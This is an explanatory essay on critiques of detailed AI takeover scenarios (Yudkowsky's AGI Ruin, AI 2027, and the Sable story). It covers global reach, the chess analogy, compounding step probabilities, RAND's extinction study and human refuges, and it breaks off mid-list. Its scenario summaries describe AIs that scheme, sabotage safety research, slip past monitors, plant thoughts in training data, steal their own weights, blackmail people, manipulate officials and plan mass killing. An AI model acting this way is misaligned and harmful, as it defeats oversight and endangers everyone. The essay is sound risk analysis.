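# Objections to detailed scenarios of a fast AI takeover: global reach, consistent capabilities, and whether an AI would keep humans alive

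## What the scenarios describe and what the objections target

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems, acting against their developers' intentions, gain effectively all power over the world. Most arguments that this could happen rest on the general claims that companies are building systems that may come to outthink people, that nobody yet knows how to give such systems reliable aims, and that a more capable agent with other aims tends to get its way. A few writers have gone further and described how it might happen step by step, sometimes month by month. In their scenarios, the AI gains control within a few years at most, and then every human dies. These scenarios are easier to picture than the general argument, but also easier to attack, because each step is a claim that critics can examine. Some critics dismiss the danger entirely, while others take it seriously but do not believe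 the scenarios.

### Takeover and extinction

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. This definition doesn't specify what factories, weapons or robots the AI can control, and much of the dispute is over how quickly the AI could use its mental advantage to gain such resources.

An AI is misaligned if its aims seriously conflict with what its developers intended. A misaligned AI may not scheme, but takeover stories need one that does. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes both kinds. One model flatters its users and covers up failed work but does not plot against the company that made it. Its successor understands that its aims differ from the company's and schemes to get its way.

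A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that nobody can stop its holder from doing what it wants. An AI could have such a lead for years before using it violently.

Extinction means that every human being dies, which is a much more extreme outcome than takeover, the collapse of civilisation or mass death. A little over eight billion people are alive, so a plague that killed 99% of them would leave about eighty million survivors.

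Takeover does not entail extinction, and in *AI 2027* the two are years apart. The scenario marks December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future, but the AI kills nobody on a large scale until the middle of 2030. For about two and a half years, people live well under its effective rule. By 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and nearly everyone receives a luxurious basic income. *AI 2027* needs a further reason for the extinction, which is that humans eventually stand in the way of the AI's expanding industry.

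### Three scenarios

The oldest and shortest of the well-known scenarios takes up a few sentences of *AGI Ruin*, an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky first posted in June 2022. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the first organisation devoted to AI safety. He imagines a highly capable AI with an internet connection. It obtains custom-made molecules from commercial suppliers and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is behind the request to combine them. This produces a crude molecular-scale factory, which builds more refined machinery. That machinery makes microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements in the air. They spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bodies and strike everywhere at once.

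Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model". He thinks existing analysis already shows that nanotechnology this powerful is physically possible, and he infers that a superintelligence would find some method at least as good, though not necessarily these particular machines. The example rests on the broader premise that a sufficiently intelligent system with almost any way to influence the world could soon acquire overwhelming powers that do not depend on human infrastructure. The scenario has no dates and hardly any events, and everyone in it dies before anyone notices a conflict.

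Yudkowsky's claim is about literal extinction. He writes that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, provided it carried out some vital task. He also writes that if anyone survives, humanity has solved the alignment problem as he means it. Evidence that some people would survive an attack therefore counts against his forecast, however many others the attack would kill.

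*AI 2027*, which appeared in April 2025, used a quite different method. It was based on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations) and comments from more than a hundred people. Its writers chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year for AI of roughly human generality, although their median guesses were somewhat later. The scenario has two endings, and in the "slowdown" ending humans keep control. The objections concern the "race" ending, in which the fictional American company OpenBrain keeps going because a Chinese rival is two months behind.

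By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and runs as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. It quietly sabotages the part of the safety research that might expose it. The company's researchers notice but have no proof, and in October a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company.

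From here, people willingly give the AI most of the power it gains. Members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals consult Agent-5 for hours every day. AI 2027 does not assume that Agent-5 is irresistibly persuasive, and claims the story would hold even if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In December 2027 Agent-5 could already attempt an open coup, but it waits because humans could probably still switch it off.

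During 2028, Agent-5 warns the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI gives Beijing the same warning about the United States. The two AIs have meanwhile reached an understanding. Both governments open special economic zones where AI plans factories that people initially build. By the end of that year, the factories make a million robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year, and trade with the human economy speeds its growth. In 2029, the two countries agree to end the arms race by replacing both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. It is meant to serve both nations but is actually a compromise between two misaligned AIs, and it has no rival.

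By early 2030 robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around the human population. Then, in mid-2030, it releases biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, and triggers them. Most people die within hours. The scenario uses a single clause to have drones kill all the survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines".

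Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies "for future study or revival". *AI 2027* says in a footnote that this arguably means only a few people actually died. The AI keeps the scans and human genomes in a memory bank, and it breeds human-like creatures that watch its research and approve of everything. So this AI puts some value on information about humans and on creatures that resemble them, but apparently none on leaving existing humans alive.

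Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the middle part follows an AI named Sable. Its maker, Galvanic, runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 AI chips (GPUs) to work on hard mathematical problems, including the unsolved Riemann hypothesis. Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and it thinks better the more chips it has. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes to a video version of the story, quotes the book's estimate that Sable produces over a trillion units of thought during the run. If each were worth one word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them.

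After an hour, Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitors no longer detect thoughts of escape. Sable knows that the company will train it further on whatever reasoning solved the problems, so it puts certain thoughts into its solutions for the training to strengthen in every later copy. It solves a few of the problems but avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, which would attract attention.

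Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies start to cooperate. They steal the model's files, obtain 2,000 GPUs through theft, fraud or blackmail, and start a copy that nobody monitors. Over the next two months Sable collects money and human helpers. Three months after that, it starts sabotaging rival AI projects. Yudkowsky and Soares limit its reach here, because it cannot get into military laboratories that have no connection to outside networks.

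Sable does not try to kill everyone at this stage because, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, it could not survive without people to maintain the data centres. Instead, it arranges the release of an engineered virus that causes a mild illness and, about a month later, cancer. Humanity turns over every GPU in the world to a public version of Sable, which works out treatments patient by patient, so Sable can choose whom to save. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead and resistance to automation has disappeared. A year after that, factories are making humanoid robots to replace the workers who keep dying.

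Sable does not become a superintelligence until three years after it leaves the laboratory. Before then it avoids rewriting itself, because the new version might not share its aims. By the third year it understands its own workings well enough to do so safely. After about a week of experiments it has molecular factories, and improved versions may double in number every hour. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably then kill the remaining people outright. Their ending does not depend on this, because waste heat from its power plants could boil the oceans, or its solar collectors could take the sunlight that crops need.

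The scenario is fast, but *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, says it was meant to be "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". The page says it was entirely plausible that Sable could have made itself superintelligent at the start. Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, found the story unpersuasive and needlessly dramatic, since he expects people to hand the economy to a misaligned AI without hacking or plagues.

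That disagreement matters for the objections because the scenarios order control and killing differently. In Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, they are a single event. Consensus-1 gains control by consent and kills later, when robots can do whatever people did. Sable kills part of humanity to gain control and kills the rest afterwards. An objection can therefore defeat one scenario and barely affect another. If nobody, however clever, could develop self-copying nanomachines quickly, the 2022 scenario fails, but *AI 2027* is unaffected because it relies on factories and drones. A refusal by governments to let an AI run their armies would weaken *AI 2027* much more than the Sable story.

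### The controversy of September 2026

This argument spread from specialists to the general public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon posted on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had worked in AI research for three years, first at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes him as expecting systems that could soon "hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources".

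Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Because Hubinger was in charge of that work, his endorsement made the warning hard to dismiss as a departing employee's complaint. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Coxon's post had drawn over 150 million views by 10 September.

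Hubinger's number is a personal estimate of the risk of extinction, but many of the figures that circulated with it use a looser definition of catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, from 10–20% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It also notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Hinton described such numbers as gut feelings. They can't establish how likely extinction is, and averaging them makes little sense.

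Readers also wanted to know how it would happen. Axios asked "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" but answered only in general terms, saying that a rogue system might copy itself, resist shutdown, make weapons or cripple infrastructure. Goedecke, a blogger who asked the same question, distinguished between an AI that kills everyone deliberately, to stop people from interfering, and one that does so as a side effect, the way builders pave over an anthill. Others rejected the premise. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, called the rhetoric "deranged" and argued that Hubinger had one specific type of AI system in mind, not AI in general. Readers who want specific steps have to go back to scenarios like the three above.

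### Reach, consistency and motive

Critics who raise these objections to the scenarios accept, for the sake of argument, that someone has built a misaligned superintelligence. Whether and when this will happen is a separate dispute. Even then, three questions remain open, and people on both sides tend to conflate them.

One objection concerns whether the AI could reach everyone. Its reach consists of the places, people and physical systems that it can affect, directly or through others. The obstacles include the isolation of submarine crews and people on remote islands, and the armies that would defend everyone else. This question is only about ability, so it can be studied separately from what an AI would choose to do. A scientist at RAND, an American policy research organisation, wrote in *Scientific American* that the team there asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether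 it would try. Takeover requires less reach than extinction, since a government can rule a country without being able to find every person in it.

The powers in a scenario may be inconsistent with each other, because technology that makes the AI formidable might also give its opponents defences and rival powers. Vitalik Buterin raised this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), asking what happens when both sides get AI superpowers. In *AI 2027*, for example, medicine has beaten most diseases by 2029, yet engineered disease kills nearly everybody a year later. A defender can reply that by then the AI runs the medicine too. That may be right, but then the plague succeeds only because the AI had already won, and the argument depends on how it came to control everything that people might have used against it.

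None of the three scenarios depends on the AI hating humans. MIRI argues that an AI could use the atoms in human bodies for something else, so it gives up some resources by leaving humans alive. But those resources may be very small compared with the rest of the solar system, and an AI might have some slight reason to give them up. If so, people could survive even if the AI were able to kill them all and nobody had any defence. They would still not regain power. In 2029, for example, Consensus-1 already controls the world, although it has harmed almost no one.

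## How much a step-by-step story can prove

Critics usually attack a scenario at its weakest step, and defenders usually reply that the step was only an example. If a critic argues that a plague would leave survivors, a defender can say that the AI would use something else. It would be absurd to require defenders to foresee the future in detail, so they must sometimes be allowed this reply, but if they are always allowed it, they can never lose the argument.

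Scenario writers make only modest claims for their details. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, a web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the Sable story isn't a prediction. Each choice in it may seem plausible, but a few such choices together make the whole path very unlikely. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, recommends using scenarios to test policies. One example in its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. The law would help little when OpenBrain must either keep using a dangerous Agent-4 or give up its lead over its Chinese rival. A supporter of the law can reply that this moment is implausible, but then the two sides are at least arguing about something specific.

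A story can be useful in this way even if it never comes true. But readers can't learn from it how likely extinction is unless someone estimates the probability of each step.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

If a takeover needs ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35% (0.9^10). At 80% per step, it is about 11%. So a reader can find each step of a scenario likely and still have good reason to expect that the whole scenario won't happen.

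Courts face the same difficulty. Schwartz and Sober's *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* describes a negligence case in which the plaintiff must prove a breach of duty, causation and damages. If each has a probability of 0.6, simple multiplication gives the whole claim a probability of 0.216. Each element is more likely than not, so the plaintiff wins if the jury judges them one at a time but loses if it judges the claim as a whole. A scenario encourages readers to judge its steps one at a time.

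Multiplying probabilities can also make likely events look unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and therefore at most 2% overall. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the reference site Arbital, explains the error. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%. A candidate who passes four such stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and people find it hard to allow for this in advance. One stage also turned out to be unnecessary, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention.

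An AI that had escaped its developers and stayed hidden for a year would likewise have shown that it was good at this sort of thing. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the AI has a 99% chance of success at every step or an 81% chance. The forecaster would initially give it a 90% chance at any single step. Multiplying ten 90% chances together gives 35%, but the AI's chance of completing all ten steps is about 51%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

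Surveys may not supply better numbers. *Against a General Factor of Doom*, by the research group AI Impacts, suggests that people whose answers to many specific questions are suspiciously correlated may just be repeating their overall opinion.

People who think takeover is likely have a more important reply: the AI needs only one route to work. If three independent routes each have a 35% chance, the chance that at least one would work is 73%. With five, it is 88%. Yudkowsky and Soares write that many paths lead to the same destination, which is why they can call their own story improbable and still be confident about the outcome.

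That gain depends on the routes being independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose every route requires the AI to stay ahead of all rival AIs, which has a 40% chance. If it does, each route independently has an 87% chance of working. Any single route then has a 35% chance overall. The chance that at least one of three routes works is only about 40%, and adding more can't raise it further, because every route fails if the AI falls behind. Shared causes therefore make one long story more likely than simply multiplying the chances of its steps suggests, but they also mean that each extra story adds less to the overall probability.

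The calculation also counts a route as available if it would have worked. An AI that picks the wrong route may not get another try, since a failed attempt would alert everybody. A superintelligence would presumably choose well, but it would have to choose before it could test the plan in the real world.

Lists of routes are as easy to pad as lists of steps. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each, which sounds cautious, give a 65% chance that at least one works. If the true figure for each is 1%, the total is below 10%. Neither side can settle the matter by making its list longer. A critic does much better to find something that every route needs. Showing that one virus would spare remote islands removes only one route, whereas showing that no weapon could reach them would remove every route to extinction, though not to takeover.

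### The plan nobody can imagine

The nanotechnology story that Yudkowsky told at MIRI uses "lower-bound" reasoning, which is familiar from mathematics. To show that the best solution to a problem scores at least 50, you only need to find one solution that scores 50, even though the best one might look completely different.

This argument is sound as long as the example works. If chemists showed that nobody could develop the machines in the story within the time available, the story would no longer be a reason to think the AI's best plan is deadly, though that plan might still be deadly.

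Some defenders then appeal to the AI's superior abilities. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that the methods in *AI 2027* might well fail. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). In the discussion under that post, Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the method a misaligned superintelligence chose "is probably better than any specific plan we can come up with".

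The usual illustration is chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be almost certain that he will lose, even though he has no idea which piece will deliver checkmate. If he could predict all the grandmaster's moves, he would be about as good himself. His failure to see how he will lose isn't reassuring, because he wouldn't see a winning plan even if there were one.

The chess comparison refutes the argument that an AI takeover is impossible because we can't see how it would be done. But it doesn't show that a winning plan exists. It could show that only if the contest between humans and an AI resembled chess in the ways that make chess predictable.

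Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, calls this defence an "annoying catch-22 paradox" in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, published in September 2026 after Coxon's resignation. People would have to be superintelligent to know what a superintelligence could do, he argues, so asking them is like asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. The paradox is real, because whenever a critic refutes a plan, defenders can reply that the AI would have a better one that no human could describe.

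Walsh's answer is weaker than his complaint. He says superintelligence may still be some distance away, but that has no bearing on what a superintelligence could do. He also ranks five scenarios from vaguest to most precise and argues that this is roughly the order from least to most probable. That can't be right if the precise scenarios are instances of the vague one, because "the AI kills everyone somehow" covers every particular method and so is at least as likely as any of them. Walsh would do better to argue that people can check the precise scenarios but not the vague one.

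A dog can't imagine a nuclear weapon, but building one still required uranium, factories and years of work. Similarly, people can argue about what any takeover plan would need without guessing the plan itself.

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, has always assumed that superintelligence is possible, but in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) he doubts that it would kill us. He complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then kill off humanity in "two or three vague paragraphs". He thinks their writers treat the physical world as a chessboard, on which the smarter player always finds a way, and so forget that moving materials takes time.

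The complaint about proportions is fair to *AI 2027*, which gives only one clause to the people who survive its plague. A defender could reply that the outcome was settled years earlier, when governments handed over power. That may be a good defence of the takeover forecast, but extinction is a further claim, and the story gives readers the least detail to check in the part that supports it.

### What makes chess predictable

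People can be confident about who will win at chess mainly because strong players have beaten weak ones in an enormous number of games. Mind Matters (2021), citing an article in *Quanta*, reports that the Go program AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to zero against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. With a record like that, people can predict the winner of the next game without knowing the moves.

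The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar contrast between p(doom) and the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 he used parish records to work out that about 36 in every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could check his figure. There are no records of wars between humanity and a superintelligence, so the prediction has to come from features that such a war would share with familiar contests.

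One of those features is that players of chess and Go can always see all the pieces. The *Quanta* article notes this and quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls games "a very, very unusual thing". An AI would not know where every submarine was or which officials suspected it. Hidden information doesn't by itself stop the stronger side from winning, since poker programs beat the best professionals without seeing their cards. But it makes the result of any single hand uncertain, so the better player needs many hands to be sure of winning, and an AI that attempted a takeover might get only one try.

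Chess rules also never change, as *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI* in *Scientific American* points out. A program can therefore play millions of practice games that are exactly like the real one. An AI could rehearse an attack in simulation, but the simulation would be wrong in places, and the AI might not know which. The rules of chess also prevent the losing player from sweeping the pieces off the board, whereas people losing to an AI could cut the power to its data centres if they noticed in time.

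I think the most important feature of the chess comparison is that both players start with equal forces, and writers on both sides of the debate neglect it. Skill decides a chess game because the armies are identical. It stops mattering once a player has too few pieces. The best player in the world, with only a king left, cannot checkmate a child. An AI running on somebody else's computers begins with almost no physical force of its own, while Consensus-1, at the end of *AI 2027*, has factories and robots all over the world. The chess comparison is therefore a good guide to how Consensus-1 would fare, but a much weaker one for a newly escaped AI, which must first get physical resources from people who may not want to give them up.

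Chess pieces also don't eat or need spare parts, and a player who gives checkmate has won. In a real conflict both sides can lose, as AI Impacts observes of Yudkowsky's image of everyone falling dead at once. An AI that killed everyone this way in a society like today's would probably doom itself as well.

Some critics add that no intelligence could predict some parts of the world. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's disks. After twelve bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of roughly 240 million, which turns an error the width of an atom into one the width of a disk. Measuring the ball's position five times more precisely makes only one more bounce predictable. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that intelligence has diminishing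 returns in chaotic systems like this one, although it can still help to predict their average behaviour.

Chaos does limit prediction, but that doesn't help humans much against an AI. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the same argument would apply to humans, who still manage to plan wars and build cities in a chaotic world. They do it by avoiding plans that depend on predicting a long chain of events exactly, by keeping reserves and by correcting course, all of which an AI could do faster. Chaos is therefore a good objection to scenarios that need a long, exactly timed plot, but a poor one to scenarios in which an AI gathers power gradually and adapts.

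Breaking into computers is probably the real contest most like chess. Software follows fixed rules, an attacker can often practise on an exact copy, and failed attempts do the attacker little harm. Financial trading and lobbying have some of these features and also reward skill, though less reliably. War has the fewest, and armies with better generals have lost because they ran out of food or ammunition or were heavily outnumbered. So the comparison with chess is strongest for the early part of a takeover, when an AI steals money and computing power, and weakest for the hunt for the last survivors.

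### Evidence and the burden of proof

A claim that names no mechanism is hard to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer because they work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about the systems that come before superintelligence. Their main target is the claim that AIs will have alien motives, though the same problem arises for the claim that an AI with such motives would win.

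The opposite claim has the same problem. Nobody can run an experiment to show that a superintelligence would fail to kill everyone, and a weaker AI's failure wouldn't prove it. Both sides have to look for evidence about the premises. If AIs with few resources kept beating well-supplied human teams in exercises that included delays, shortages and hidden information, that would support the chess comparison where it is now weakest. The comparison would look weaker if each new generation of AI reasoned far better than the last but gained hardly any advantage in such exercises.

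Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through a stage in which, like Microsoft today, they are neither easy to switch off nor able to conquer the world, and they think this will give people plenty of chances to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from this stage would apply later, because an AI that can't yet win has different options from one that can. I think this is a better reason to distrust evidence about an AI's loyalty than evidence about its abilities, since a weak AI may have good reason to hide its aims, while the time it takes to build a factory is much harder to fake.

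The burden of proof depends on the claim. A Lawfare review of the book calls its central thesis unproven, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. That is a serious fault in an argument for near-certainty, but it does less damage to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which needs only a moderate chance that some route works. People who say extinction is practically impossible also have a heavy burden. They must either rule out every route, including those nobody has thought of, or show that every route needs something the AI couldn't get.

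The burden of proof in policy is different again. A civil court can decide on a probability just above one half because a mistake in either direction is about equally bad. In policy, wrongly dismissing a 10% risk of extinction would be far worse than taking some unnecessary precautions. This is a reason to act on weak evidence, though it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario of three to five pages, running to about 2035, in which the misaligned AIs win the trust of leaders and still cannot take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defences, because by the time anyone could, the AIs might already be undermining them. He also conceded that real events would be "a lot less... clean" than *AI 2027*, perhaps more like a messy war than a single decisive strike. A rival scenario would also be a long chain of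 steps, so its improbability would prove no more than the original's, but it would be useful for showing where the two stories diverge. Demski thinks they diverge over whether there will be many powerful AIs that don't all take the same side, which Buterin's hopes require.

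## Whether an AI could kill people everywhere

To cause human extinction, an AI would have to kill everyone, including people on remote islands and in forests that outsiders rarely enter, so critics have good reason to start with the question of global reach.

The argument that an AI could not cause human extinction has three premises. First, the AI would have to kill every group of people large enough to keep the species going, or leave it unable to survive. Second, such groups live all over the planet, and some have almost no contact with anyone else. Third, no tool that an AI could get would reach all of them. Hardly anyone disputes that people are widely scattered, so the argument depends on the third premise. Three researchers at RAND tried to test it in 2025.

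### The RAND study

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it, counting only the death of every human as extinction. They took three dangers that people commonly see as threats to the species (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and worked out how an AI might exploit each one.

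The word "conclusively" makes this hypothesis easy to defend, because a scenario that would probably but not certainly kill everyone doesn't refute it. So even if the hypothesis had easily passed all three tests, extinction could still be quite likely.

It did best on nuclear war. The team considered that a government might give an AI a role in launch decisions, or that an AI might deceive the people who make them or take control of the weapons itself. But even an AI that launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads could not target everybody. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, cites one estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine, which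 would leave about three billion alive. Other modellers expect much less smoke and a milder outcome. The conclusion that some people would survive depends on the size of today's arsenals. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and an AI with its own factories could presumably build more than exist now.

The RAND team could not determine whether a pathogen could kill everyone. They thought that nearly 100% lethality and rapid worldwide spread were probably achievable, and that the main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves when they heard about the outbreak. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them as saying they "cannot rule out the possibility" of extinction.

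The hypothesis was weakest on climate change. People could survive faster warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles, but industry can also make far more potent greenhouse gases, which last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Vermeer and his colleagues call this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but add that it is unclear how an AI would help to bring it about.

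Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone. That fairly describes the practical difficulties, but the climate result undermines his initial reason, because people's adaptability and dispersal wouldn't protect them if the whole atmosphere became deadly. They would survive because somebody would notice gas production on this scale and stop it. Vermeer therefore recommends restricting such gases, improving pandemic surveillance and reducing the number of nuclear weapons, but these measures, like detecting and stopping the gas production, depend on humans still being in charge.

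### What a 99.99% death toll leaves

About 8.2 billion people are alive. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 820,000, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To get from 820,000 down to 5,000, an AI would have to kill more than 99% of the people who survived the pathogen. In total, it would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity.

Estimates of the minimum number of people needed to keep the species alive vary widely. In *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated a spaceship crew who have children according to a plan that avoids inbreeding. They found that 98 people could be enough, which they describe as a lower limit. In Euronews' *How many humans would it take to keep our species alive* (2018), Marin says the same calculation works for the survivors of a catastrophe on Earth.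 The anthropologist Cameron Smith had earlier estimated that the crew would need between 14,000 and 44,000 people, and he objects that a purely genetic minimum leaves out real-world concerns. Even so, he told Live Science that populations in the low hundreds can probably survive for many centuries.

Conservation biologists have a rule of thumb for endangered species based on the "effective" population, roughly the number of individuals who pass on their genes, which is usually much smaller than the total. The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth* applies the rule to humans. Avoiding inbreeding takes 250 to 500 people, and keeping enough genetic variety to adapt to new conditions takes 2,500 to 5,000. Other animals seem to need similar numbers. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a median of 5,816 adults across 102 vertebrate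 populations.

Even Smith's highest figure is only about a twentieth of 820,000, so the critics seem to have plenty of room for error. But the comparison assumes that the survivors could find each other. If the plague spared one person in 10,000 at random, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors and most villages would have none. Those 100 people would just exceed the minimum for Marin and Beluffi's spaceship, but they would not have been selected or given supplies as a crew would be. A contributor to the discussion of *Population After a Catastrophe* suggests that even hundreds of millions of survivors might fall into a long decline in numbers. On the other hand, small groups have sometimes done very well. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, quotes an estimate that the populations of the Americas and Polynesia each began with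 fewer than 100 founders.

The 99.99% figure also doesn't distinguish between people who catch the disease and recover and people who never catch it. A deadlier disease kills more of the first group but none of the second. If it kills everyone it infects but reaches only 99.99% of the world's population, 820,000 people still survive, and they live together in communities that already know how to manage without outsiders. They would have a much better chance than the same number of people scattered through empty cities.

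For the same reason, a second weapon might kill few of the people who survived the first. The RAND team points out that a capable enemy would probably combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone. If two attacks each killed 99.99% of people, and surviving one gave no advantage in surviving the other, only about 82 people would be left. If the same remote communities escaped both attacks, 820,000 would be left. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls total extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats combined.

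Past epidemics have fallen far short of killing everyone. According to research that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and the diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous people there. But nobody designed those diseases, so they are weak evidence about how many people a disease designed to kill everyone would kill.

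### The people hardest to reach

Beckstead, then at Oxford University, looked at who would be most likely to survive a global catastrophe. An American nuclear submarine has a crew of more than 100 and can stay underwater for over 90 days. Switzerland's communal bunkers have room for the whole population and food for four and a half months. One company advertises shelters that can support people for six months to five years. There are also more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples, who don't depend on modern technology.

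An AI that could wait would not need to find the submarines or the bunkers, because the people in them would eventually have to come out for food. Waiting would not work on uncontacted peoples, who get their own food where they live. If there were 100 of these peoples with an average of 100 members, they would number 10,000, which by most estimates is enough to sustain a human population. But each group on its own would be close to the minimum, and the groups live far apart.

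Whole countries could hold out too. Researchers from the University of Otago and Adapt Research ranked 20 island nations as places from which to rebuild a technological society, and New Zealand came second. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) later scored islands from 0 to 1 and put Australia first at 0.71, ahead of New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58. A refuge may not have to be an island. *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2022) describes research which concluded that China and Western Australia served as refuges during the first two years of Covid-19.

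A summary of *No Place to Hide?*, a review of 152 documents on surviving global catastrophes, gives Covid-19 excess death rates of 64.8 per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021 than they would have had in normal times.

They had time to close their borders because people were visibly falling ill elsewhere. The plague in *AI 2027* infects almost everyone before anybody notices, so Australia would close its borders too late. That would eliminate most of the survivors the critics are counting on, but not people who were isolated all along. In their review, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) also conclude that no place is resilient against every kind of catastrophe. For instance, isolation helps in a pandemic, but it leaves a country far from help when its infrastructure fails. An AI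 could combine attacks to exploit this.

Beckstead doubts that any of these refuges would help much against a "runaway AI". He puts it in the same category as an alien invasion, because such a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying the survivors. Unlike an epidemic, an AI could search for survivors. But Beckstead assumes that the AI would still be powerful after the catastrophe, and that depends on how much of its equipment still works.

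### Finishing the job after society collapses

An AI that killed most of humanity too early could lose the means of killing the rest. Diseases travel with people, so once most people are dead and planes and ships have stopped, a disease has no way of reaching a distant island. To kill the people it missed, the AI would have to find small groups across the whole planet and send something to kill them, which requires vehicles, fuel, communications and repairs. The people who used to provide these would be dead or in hiding. By then, according to the RAND team, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

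This problem lies behind one of the four things that the team thinks an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- It must have extinction as an objective.
- It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
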